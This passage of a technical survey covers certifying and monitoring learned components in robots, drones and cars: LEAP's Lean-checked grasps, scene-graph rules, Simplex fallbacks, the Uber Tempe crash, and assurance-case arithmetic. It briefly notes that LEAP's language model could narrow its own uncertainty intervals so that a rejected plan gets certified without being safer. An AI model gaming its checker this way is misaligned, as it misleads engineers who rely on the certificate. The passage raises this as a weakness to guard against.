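FEARL's safety network chooses among three or four actions, but a robot arm picking up a mug has a continuum of choices, since it can grip the handle, the rim or the side at many points and lift along many paths. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the set of all valid actions in Lean. Other software then picks an action from the set and checks it before the arm moves.

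The set consists of inequalities *g*ᵢ(*q*, *θ*) ≥ 0, where *q* is the action and *θ* describes the scene. Some inequalities express the goal, others the physics, and others the limits of the robot. The system knows the scene only approximately, and the robot carries out commands only approximately. An action *q* is therefore certified if

*g*ᵢ(*q′*, *θ*) ≥ 0 for every *i*, every scene *θ* that fits the observations, and every *q′* the robot might perform when told to do *q*

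For a mug, this works as follows:

1. Vision software finds the mug and estimates its shape and position. The language model records each quantity as an interval. In one of the paper's examples, the mass of a cup is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms.
2. The language model writes the inequalities, using a library of physical laws. For a grip on the rim, the jaws must fit around the rim, the joints must stay within their limits, and the mug must end up lifted. Friction must also hold the weight, so 2*μN* ≥ *mg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *N* the grip force, *m* the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Lean rejects any formula that mixes units, such as one that adds a force to a length.
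3. A solver searches for an action that satisfies the inequalities. If there are several, it prefers the one that best meets a separate objective, such as the estimated chance of success.
4. A checker computes the lowest value that each inequality could take. Suppose *μ* is 0.5 and the solver proposes a grip force of 3.5 newtons. The friction margin is 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 newtons for the lightest possible mug but 3.5 − 3.9 = −0.4 for the heaviest, so the checker refuses to certify the action. A force of 5 newtons passes, even if the gripper is half a newton too weak.
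5. The arm carries out the certified action once. If no action passes, the language model gathers more observations or revises what it wrote.

The checker uses interval arithmetic on whole numbers, so it makes no rounding errors. Lean can produce a formal proof of the result on request. Interval arithmetic can be too pessimistic, so a failed check doesn't show that the action would fail. When the intervals are too wide for a certificate, the system can estimate the chance of success from random scenes, and it labels such plans differently.

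Fan and colleagues demonstrate the physics with a transparent cup that the robot has to keep level. The robot can hold an empty cup by the rim, the handle or the side. Water doubles the estimated mass, so a cup held off-centre twists harder in the gripper. A rim grip would then have to be 26 millimetres deep instead of 13, and a handle grip would need 43 millimetres of bar, but the handle has only 23. That leaves the side grip, which the arm used to lift the full cup. When a language model controlled the arm directly, it put the gripper's jaws in the water. The demonstration was not verified from end to end, because an operator chose the grips for the empty cup and set the final lift and jaw openings for the full one.

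The main test on a real arm was to put a ball in a bowl and then the bowl on a plate. Out of five attempts with each ball, LEAP succeeded five times with a tennis ball, four with a baseball and four with a golf ball. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that chose each movement of the gripper directly, succeeded three times with the tennis ball, never with the baseball and twice with the golf ball. The two systems may differ in language model as well as method, since LEAP usually uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

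LEAP also judged whether 30 recorded movements would succeed. Half of them did, and LEAP was right about all 30. GPT-6 Astra was right about only two. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 15, so GPT-6 Astra's score is probably better evidence of how it handled the question than of the value of formal checks.

The simulated tests are larger:

| Benchmark | LEAP | Best other system | Language model acting directly |
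|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 95.0% | 87.0% | 48.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| RoboDojo | 73.8% | 70.2% | 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| RoboCasa365 | 90.1% | 85.6% | – |

LIBERO-PRO gives the most informative comparison because all the systems tested there used the same language model, but much of LEAP's advantage came from a second attempt. With only one plan per task, LEAP succeeded in 61.5% of the 200 cases. Letting it observe again and replan once fixed 67 of the 77 failures. On RoboDojo, LEAP executed only plans with a Lean proof and still failed in 26% of episodes. Those failures include episodes in which it found no plan to certify and any in which a certified plan went wrong.

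A certified plan can fail because the proof covers only what the language model wrote. Fan and colleagues state that the proof doesn't establish that the real scene lies within the intervals, that the arm follows its commands, that the inequalities hold between the checked points of a movement, or that contact obeys the chosen laws.

LEAP thus relies on its language model to write the requirements as well, whereas in FEARL people write the properties and the large model can't alter them. If LEAP's model omits the requirement that the cup stay level, the checker can certify a movement that spills the water. After a failed check, the system doesn't let the model weaken the goal. But the model may still revise its intervals, and a narrower range for the mass could turn a rejected plan into a certified one without making it any safer.

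### Scene graphs and rules

A third way to create a boundary is to turn the image into statements a person can read. A *scene graph* lists the objects in view, their attributes and the relations between them, with entries such as "region 4 is grass" and "region 4 is near region 7". Zheng and colleagues use the broader term *symbolic world model* for any explicit description of this kind, including maps and digital twins. They recommend it as a boundary because safety rules are about objects and distances, not pixels.

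Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSYMLAND*, built such a system to help drones choose where to land. A small network labels each part of the camera image as grass, water, paving, a person and so on. Ordinary code groups the labels into regions, estimates how large and flat each region is, and works out which regions are close together. Every statement carries a probability. A program in Scallop, a language for logical rules with probabilities, then applies rules such as this one, which I have simplified:

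region *x* is hazardous if *y* is a person and *x* is near *y*

If the two conditions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, and the program treats them as independent, this rule supports "hazardous" with a weight of about 0.86. The program combines the strongest such arguments into a safety score for each region. It discards any region that looks hazardous in any of several consecutive frames, or whose outline shifts erratically, and ranks the rest according to the mission.

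OpenAI's o3 language model drafted the rules before deployment, and experts corrected them after examining cases where the system failed. No language model runs on the drone. If an operator wants the drone to stay farther from people, an engineer can change one rule without retraining the network. The system also records which rules led to each decision.

The system chose a safe landing point in 61 of 72 simulated scenes. The best of four alternatives succeeded in 57, and a version with the same scene graph but plain true-or-false rules succeeded in 58. These differences are too small to show much about the value of probabilities. The system also left less room for error in its tightest cases. The nearest obstacle was within 28 pixels in a fifth of its successful landings, compared with about 42 pixels for the runner-up.

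Running the rules took only 0.02 of the roughly 1.04 seconds needed to process each image on a small onboard computer. Building the scene graph took more than half the time.

Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from labelling errors. In one scene, the network labelled a paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paving, so the rules were applied correctly to a wrong description of the scene. NeuroSymLand has been tested but not proved safe, and it only selects a landing site, so another system would have to fly the drone there.

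### Neural networks inside the specification

Rules about "a person" or "a stop sign" are hard to use in a proof, because the verifier needs to know which images contain one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose to let a second network decide. Suppose *f* is a network that drives a car, and *g* is a separate network trained only to recognise stop signs. The property is then

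for every image *x*, if *g*(*x*) = "stop sign", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

Xie and colleagues slightly modified the verifier Marabou so that it treats the two networks as one and searches for an image that breaks the rule.

The same idea helps define which images a camera could produce. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the image is unlike those in its training data. A property can therefore be restricted to images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. When Xie and colleagues verified networks that read handwritten digits, the counterexamples found without this restriction looked like random noise. The ones they show with it resembled digits, which makes them much more useful for fixing the network.

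The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and took images no larger than 28 by 28 pixels. For digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one that ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved that whenever *g* recognised a given sign, *f* did too. This is surprising because the proof covers every possible image, including noise, on which two separately trained networks would normally disagree sometimes. Xie and colleagues suggest that the images' low resolution explains it. It may also be that *g* rarely or never recognised the sign, which would make the property true but nearly vacuous.

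The method in general has the same weakness. If *g* misses a stop sign covered in snow, the property does not constrain *f*, and the car may drive on without violating the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to fail on the same inputs. They also suggest that regulators supply approved versions of *g*. Everyone would then use the same definition of a stop sign, but somebody would still have to test how well it matches real stop signs.

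### Whether the symbols match the world

A label can be wrong in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If engineers train its network only on whether the car stops, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The car still satisfies the rule because it stops correctly every time. But if engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights, the ambulance may also drive into pedestrians.

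Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Checking the rules more thoroughly can't remove it, because the rules are correct and the car obeys them. Engineers can label the intermediate concepts in the training data so that the network learns "pedestrian" and "red light" separately, but that takes much more work than recording whether the car should have stopped. FEARL avoids the problem for its safety properties by taking *s* directly from sensors such as lasers, which can misread a distance but don't need training to measure it.

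Even a correct observation can lose information when it is passed to the rules. Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe a screw-fastening robot that stores a source and a confidence with every fact. The camera system identifies a screw's thread as M3 with confidence 0.70, while the design files list the hole as M3 with certainty. When the planner checks whether the two are compatible, the result is "true". The 0.70 is still stored with the original fact, but a planner that reads only the result would treat an uncertain match as certain. The researchers intend the planner to hold back when confidence is low, though their example is a design, not an experiment.

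The scene graph's probabilities also need to be *calibrated*, meaning that statements given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (2025), an earlier paper on NeuroSymLand, describes them as calibrated, but Qian and colleagues list calibration as future work. Until someone measures calibration, a safety threshold of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any known failure rate.

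Spatial relations can change meaning too. Qian and colleagues report clearances in pixels. If a pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, a clearance of 28 pixels is 56 centimetres, but it is 2.8 metres if the drone is higher up, where a pixel might cover 10 centimetres. A rule about being "near" a person protects that person only if the translation from image to graph accounts for the drone's height. Zheng and colleagues therefore want interfaces to specify units, coordinates, the time for which a statement is valid, and what a component should report when it can't determine an answer. They also propose verifying the translation itself, since a scene graph can have the right format and still misplace an obstacle.

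Some requirements can't be expressed through the interface. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. Laser distances and the robot's position aren't enough to check this, because they don't distinguish a glass cup from a plastic one. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 75 simulated tasks that shows how common such requirements are. Two of its five groups concern collisions, which distance sensors could in principle detect. Other groups require the robot to grasp an object only by a safe part, or to recognise that an instruction is dangerous.

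LEAP's language of forces and masses can express some of what FEARL's sensors can't. The cup demonstration limited the grip force to 15 newtons, and a similar limit could require a robot to handle a wine glass gently. But someone would have to know how much force the glass can withstand, and the vision system would have to recognise that it is glass.

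## How interface assumptions fail and how they are monitored

LEAP's proof about a cup applies only if the cup's mass lies in the stated interval, and the theorem about the car in a crosswind applies only if the sensor's error stays within 0.25 units.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied what researchers assume when they claim a guarantee for a cyber-physical system, meaning a physical machine under computer control. They write the role of assumptions as an implication:

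(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 concern verification, 36 control and 25 runtime assurance (methods that check or correct a system while it operates). They looked for phrases that introduce a condition, such as "provided that", and also recorded conditions that a paper relied on without stating. This gave them 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then developed 14 labels for the assumptions and grouped them into four categories:

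| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the model, how well it fits the machine, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, starting states, limits of motors and brakes, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of learned perception | 8.5% |

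The smallest category covers the assumptions that matter most for TaxiNet. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception implicit, and rarely state any about neural networks. They don't count how often this happens, but infer it from how scarce these labels are even where a guarantee plainly depends on good measurements.

That evidence is indirect. Some perception assumptions are probably counted under the broad label "system abstraction", which accounts for 35.5% of the total, and the researchers say their search favoured papers on modelling and verification. But the gap still matters in practice, because engineers can't monitor an assumption that nobody has written down.

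### Five ways an assumption can fail

The most familiar failure is a change in conditions. TaxiNet's error rates on a bright taxiway are a poor guide to its error rates on a dark one. Amazon, whose test site is in Oregon, met a similar problem with its delivery drones. Flying Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, after flying in the Arizona desert, the company paused flights over concerns that dust was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors. Fresh data from the new location, of the kind Peper and colleagues use, can reveal such a shift before deployment, but only if engineers collect it while the dust is blowing.

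A correct measurement can also arrive too late. The braking car described earlier travels 1 metre between samples and starts braking at 11.5 metres. If two samples in a row go missing, it travels 3 metres without a new estimate, so the threshold has to rise to 13.5 metres. Li and colleagues commend a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay for stating this kind of assumption exactly, as a limit on the number of missing measurements in every window of a given length. An average loss rate would be too weak, because a 20% loss could mean 20 missing samples in a row out of 100, during which the car would travel 21 metres.

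Stale data can be worse than missing data. If the software fills gaps in the data by repeating the last estimate, a car that last measured 12 metres will keep reading 12 metres and never brake. A time stamp on each message would let the controller detect that the estimate is old.

Mismatched units are harder to notice because the numbers may look reasonable. Suppose TaxiNet's network reported the heading error in radians and the controller treated it as degrees. An error of 10 degrees would arrive as 0.17. With the aeroplane 5 metres off the line, the Cessna controller would output −3.8 degrees of steering instead of −8.1, and a check on the permitted range would not detect the mistake. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated them as newton-seconds.

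Mismatched coordinate frames cause the same problem. TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing. If it sat 3 metres from the aeroplane's centre and the network reported the camera's offset from the centreline instead of the aeroplane's, the controller would steer the camera onto the centreline and leave the aeroplane 3 metres to the left, twice Boeing's 1.5-metre limit. Engineers would not detect this error if they tested the network's output against the camera's position.

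Redundant sensors can fail together. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut power to their propellers within four minutes of each other, at heights of 66 and 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, had made the software register a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the record of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Since both drones failed with the same sensor and software, a second identical lidar on each would probably have been a poor backup.

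The previous model also had two metal switches that the ground pushed in on landing, and it confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon calls it irresponsible to assume that the switches would have prevented the crashes, and says it has found other ways to replicate their function. The switches also shared a weakness, since if mud had jammed both, they would have outvoted a correct lidar reading.

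Such shared causes can account for most of the risk. If two sensors fail independently, each in one landing in 1,000, both fail in one landing in a million. A single cause that disables both in one landing in 10,000 makes a double failure about 100 times as likely.

Finally, changing the controller can invalidate earlier measurements of a sensor's error, even if the sensor is unchanged. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) models an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle's heading estimate lags during turns, so its error scales with the commanded turn and can be up to 1.5 times as large. The error is at most 15 degrees with a controller that never commands a turn of more than 10 degrees, but it can reach 30 degrees if a new controller commands turns of 20 degrees.

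### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and an operator sat inside to take over in an emergency. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 45 miles per hour.

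1. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. At that speed, hard braking on a dry road takes about 30 metres.
2. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost her previous path. It also assumed that an unknown object was stationary. It therefore never correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car.
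3. With 1.5 seconds left, according to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, the system planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary obstacle. It then identified a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan.
4. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid one within its braking limits. The design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead.
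5. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

Perception failed because Uber's classifier assigned the wrong labels, but the tracking software handled each new label as designed, and the braking logic also worked as designed. The tracker depended on each object keeping its label, which the classifier did not guarantee. The braking logic depended on an attentive operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked its operators' attention and had removed the second operator from its cars.

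Written contracts would have exposed the first mismatch, because the tracker's assumption had no matching guarantee. Engineers could then have made the tracker keep an object's past positions regardless of its label. The requirements also had a gap that no interface check would have revealed. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

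The decision not to brake at the last moment probably mattered as well. If the car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact, hard braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 10 to 25 miles per hour, depending on how quickly the brakes took effect.

### Turning an assumption into a monitor

A runtime monitor can check only what the vehicle can observe, but most interface assumptions refer to the true state, which the vehicle can't observe. Monitors therefore usually check a consequence of the assumption. If every distance estimate in the braking example is within 0.5 metres of the truth and the car moves 1 metre between samples, each estimate must be between 0 and 2 metres less than the one before. A fall of 2.3 metres shows that at least one of the two estimates broke the assumption, provided that the speed is right.

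This monitor cannot detect a constant error. A sensor that always reads 0.8 metres too far also violates the assumption, but the error cancels out when the monitor subtracts one estimate from the next. To detect it, engineers need an independent reference, such as a second sensor or a landmark at a known position.

How much history a monitor needs depends on the assumption it checks. An object takes 3.7 seconds to fall 66 metres, so a monitor that stored the last few seconds of altitude readings could reject a sudden jump from 66 metres to ground level, but it would miss a reading that drifted down at a plausible speed. In the Tempe case, a few seconds of labels would have been enough to show that the classifier kept changing its output for an object in nearly the same place.

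A longer history also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response. Suppose a monitor examines ten frames per second and wrongly flags 1% of them. If it reacts to a single flagged frame, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it waits for three flagged frames in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms come about 28 hours apart. But waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which the braking car travels 2 metres, so the braking threshold has to rise by the same amount. The monitor can wait only as long as there is still enough time and space for the recovery manoeuvre.

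Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors for the underwater vehicle show what this involves in practice. The vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The proof that it will do so rests on two assumptions:

- The vehicle's current distance and heading lie in a region for which verification succeeded. The monitor maintains many guesses about the distance and heading, weights them by how well they match the observations, and reports the share of the total weight that lies inside the region.
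- The vehicle moves and senses as the model predicts. A second monitor tests whether the last four observations are consistent with the model. A jammed fin, for example, would make the vehicle turn more slowly than predicted.

### Confidence that the proof still applies

Each of these monitors outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues' method, *confidence composition*, combines these numbers in three steps into a single estimate of the chance that the guarantee still applies.

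First, the engineers verify the system and write a logical formula over the assumptions that is sufficient for safety. For the underwater vehicle, the formula is "A₁ and A₂".

Second, they calibrate each monitor on recorded runs. The correction replaces a raw output *m* with

*m′* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* log(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + *d*))

where *c* and *d* are two constants fitted to the data.

Third, they combine the calibrated outputs according to the formula. If both assumptions are necessary and treated as independent, the combined confidence is the product:

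M = M₁ × M₂

When both assumptions must hold, confidences of M₁ = 0.9 and M₂ = 0.8 multiply to give 0.72. If either assumption alone were enough, as with redundant sensors, the combined confidence would be M₁ + M₂ − M₁M₂, or 0.98.

The combined monitor estimates the probability that the assumptions hold, but engineers want to know whether the vehicle will be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the estimate's average calibration error with respect to safety is at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃. The term *e*₁ bounds the chance that the system is safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, *e*₂ bounds the chance that the modelled system is safe although the assumptions fail, and *e*₃ is the combined monitor's own calibration error. The first two terms matter because a monitor for an overly strict assumption would constantly raise alarms about a vehicle that was in no danger.

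The tests covered 194 simulated runs of the underwater vehicle and 2,002 runs of the Mountain Car exercise. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes. The ranking score is the chance that a moment with a safe outcome receives a higher confidence than one with an unsafe outcome, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking score | Underwater: calibration error | Underwater: ranking score |
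|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Second alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

The product clearly beat both single monitors on the mountain car, but only slightly beat the first monitor on the underwater vehicle. The last two methods use joint recordings of both monitors to learn how to combine their outputs, so engineers can no longer develop each monitor separately.

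These figures are too weak for a monitor to be the final check on safety. In its worst range of confidence, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This removed the overstatement on the underwater vehicle, but the average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. It hardly helped on the mountain car. They suggest using the method as an early warning.

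The theoretical bounds are also loose. For the mountain car, the largest calibration errors of the two monitors were 0.157 and 0.322. With these values, the product theorem's upper bound on the average error is above 0.53, while the measured error in predicting the assumptions was 0.087.

Ruchkin and colleagues describe the independence assumption as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But the effect of a shared cause depends on how the formula combines the assumptions, and it is most dangerous where engineers rely on redundancy. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together. The true probability of safety is then 0.9, whether safety needs both assumptions or only one. If it needs both, assuming independence gives 0.81, which is too cautious. If it needs only one, assuming independence gives 0.99, which understates the risk tenfold.

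### Switching while recovery is still possible

An alarm helps only if the vehicle has something safe to do next. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, supplies it. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with learned components. It combines a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In each control cycle:

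1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out every state the system might reach under that command before the next decision.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once.

The third step needs a precise notion of "could still". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of *recoverable* states. All of them are safe, and if the simple controller starts in R, it keeps the system in R from then on. Let X be the set of states the vehicle might be in now, given the errors in its estimates, and let Δ be the time until the next decision. The monitor accepts a command *u* only if

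Reach(X, *u*, Δ) ⊆ R

where Reach is the set of all states the system can pass through during that time. If the vehicle starts in R, it can never leave. An accepted command keeps it in R until the next decision, and after a rejected one it is still in R when the simple controller takes over.

For the braking car at 10 metres per second, a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 10 metres away, and the condition gives the same 11.5-metre threshold as before. If the capable controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car would be faster at the next decision and need more room to stop, so the monitor must reject the command unless the estimated distance is at least about 11.9 metres. At an estimated 11.7 metres, the car may coast but not accelerate.

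A monitor that switched only when the car was half a second from hitting the obstacle would switch too late. The car would be 5 metres away and would still crash at about 7 metres per second.

A monitor on a moving vehicle has to compute reachable sets quickly. One method, which the 2020 paper describes as common, needs less computation because it shrinks R in advance by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The monitor then only has to check whether the current state lies in the smaller set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes the sets online for a short horizon. Its monitor switches to the safety controller if the vehicle's reachable set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. This works only if the horizon is long enough for the safety controller to recover. The method also assumes that the other vehicle keeps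 its speed and direction, which is false if it brakes suddenly.

In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural controller when it is safe to do so, and retrains it after it proposes a potentially unsafe command. The test systems include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. For machines made of several components, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule using that component's assumptions about its surroundings. A local switch then protects the guarantee the other components depend on.

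A shield, such as the one FEARL uses where its safety network has no certificate, is similar but need not hand over control. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies a shield to every command. The robot generates 8 or 16 candidate movements, a learned model ranks them by predicted risk and progress, and a fixed check of the robot's geometry and limits removes the unacceptable ones. If none are left, the robot tries four fallbacks in order: stopping, backing up to an earlier position, searching again for a plan, and asking a person for help.

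The learned model can change which acceptable movement the robot chooses, but it can't make the shield accept a movement that fails the check. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the ranking to the shield raised the success rate by 7 percentage points. The model still failed to predict 14% of collisions, so the shield remains necessary.

### When the monitor uses the same sensors

A Simplex system can fail completely if its perception misses an obstacle. The capable controller keeps driving, the monitor computes that the road ahead is clear, and the simple controller would not brake even if it were in charge. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this by explicitly assuming that the free space reported to the shield is free, to within the sensor's stated confidence, and they exclude sensor blind spots from their guarantee.

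Enlarging X to cover estimation errors helps when the estimated distance to an obstacle is slightly wrong, but not when perception misses the obstacle altogether. The safety layer needs its own way to detect missed obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022) runs a separate obstacle detector alongside the neural driving software, using an algorithm simple enough to verify. The neural software drives until the safety layer finds a missed obstacle that poses a risk of collision. The safety layer then abandons the journey to avoid the crash.

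The guarantee is deliberately limited to missed obstacles that the simple detector can find, so that detector doesn't need to recognise traffic lights or predict what a cyclist will do. This limit makes the design practical, since a verifiable algorithm that could do everything the neural network does would make the network unnecessary.

The fallback also relies on assumptions about the vehicle itself. If a wet road reduces the braking car's deceleration from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 17 metres to stop, and many states that the monitor classifies as recoverable no longer are. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Perception Simplex to aircraft that land vertically and checks the system's control limits in real time, so the monitor doesn't need a fixed value that is dangerous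 in bad conditions or needlessly cautious in good ones.

A separate safety layer also has to be switched on. Volvo had equipped Uber's test car with emergency braking designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, but the braking was set to deactivate whenever Uber's system was being tested. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors.

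## Turning evidence about components into a certificate

Somebody has to decide whether these proofs, measurements and monitors show that the whole machine is safe enough to use. Developers usually argue that it is in an *assurance case*, a structured document that links a claim about the whole system to the evidence for it. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a car with automatic emergency braking to stay more than a stated distance from the vehicle ahead throughout at least a stated share of cases, with a stated confidence. Their tool, ScenicProver, builds the assurance case for such a claim and calculates the numbers.

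### Proofs, tests and promises

ScenicProver attaches two numbers to a contract. One is a lower bound *p* on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The other is a confidence *c*, which means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would be correct at least a fraction *c* of the time. Three kinds of evidence can supply these numbers:

- A proof in Lean gives *p* = 1 with full confidence, because it covers every possible run.
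- Simulation gives a bound that depends on how many runs succeed. If all *n* runs succeed, *p* = (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), so 1,752 runs without a failure support a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence.
- An assumption gives whatever numbers the engineer enters. Vin and colleagues use assumptions for suppliers' specifications, such as a radar whose error stays within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide.

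The finished assurance case is a tree with the claim about the system at the top. Each branch ends in a proof, a set of simulation counts, or the word "Assumed", so a reviewer can see which numbers nobody has checked.

### How the numbers combine

Suppose two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂. They break them in at most 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂ of runs, so at least one of them breaks its contract in at most the sum of the two. The probability that both contracts hold is therefore at least

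1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

Component failure rates add up, so if 20 components each satisfy their contracts in 99.9% of runs, the guarantee for the whole system is only 1 − 20 × 0.001, or 98%. To guarantee 99.9% for the system, each component would need to satisfy its contract in 99.995% of runs.

This means that splitting a system requires many more tests if tests are the only evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the system is 99.9% reliable, engineers who tested its 20 components separately would need about 119,000 failure-free runs of each, or 2.4 million in total. Testing the whole system would take about 3,000. Splitting therefore saves tests only if proofs cover most of the components, or if the results remain useful after the system changes.

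The bound doesn't require failures to be independent. If two components each fail in one run in 1,000, both contracts hold in 99.9% of runs when the failures always coincide and in 99.8% when they never do. The formula gives the lower figure.

Confidences multiply if the evidence for each component is independent, even if the components' failures are not, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%. The evidence is not independent if two teams test their components on the same recorded drives, since both results will be too optimistic if those drives happen to be unusually easy. In practice, the independence requirement matters little at high confidence, because adding the chances of error instead of multiplying the confidences needs no independence and gives almost the same result. For 20 components at 99.9%, it gives 98% instead of 98.02%.

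A mistake shared by all the tests is more serious. If a simulator makes rain look too light, every bound that relies on it may be wrong, and neither way of combining confidences accounts for that. The probabilities must also refer to the same mix of conditions. An engineer can't add a result for a radar in the Arizona desert to one for a camera in Oregon and get a guarantee for a car in either place.

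### Emergency braking in simulation

In the braking study, the goal is to establish that the car always stays more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. A Lean proof shows that the controller orders full braking whenever the estimated gap is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that the speedometer is exact, and that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. The remaining component is perception, whose contract requires every distance estimate to be within 0.1 metres of the true distance.

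In 35% of cases, the weather is good enough for the laser and the vehicle ahead is wide enough for the radar. The suppliers' guarantees and a proof about the median of the three sensors then settle the matter, so the tool can spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. There, the tests support a bound of 93.34%. Counting the covered cases as certain successes raises the bound for perception as a whole to 95.59%. The figure for the car is then

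95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

with a confidence of 99.9% × 99.9%, or 99.8%. Without the suppliers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gives 91.55%:

| | Without supplier guarantees | With supplier guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by proof | 0% | 35% |
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs with an inaccurate estimate | 220 | 197 |
| Bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed figure for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
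| Bound for the car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The left-hand column also splits the car into parts, although Vin and colleagues present it as testing the system as a monolith. It tests only perception and assumes the same 99% for the brakes. A test of the whole car would count the runs in which the gap fell to 5 metres or less. It might well have produced a better figure than either column, because an estimate that is wrong by 0.2 metres will often do no harm.

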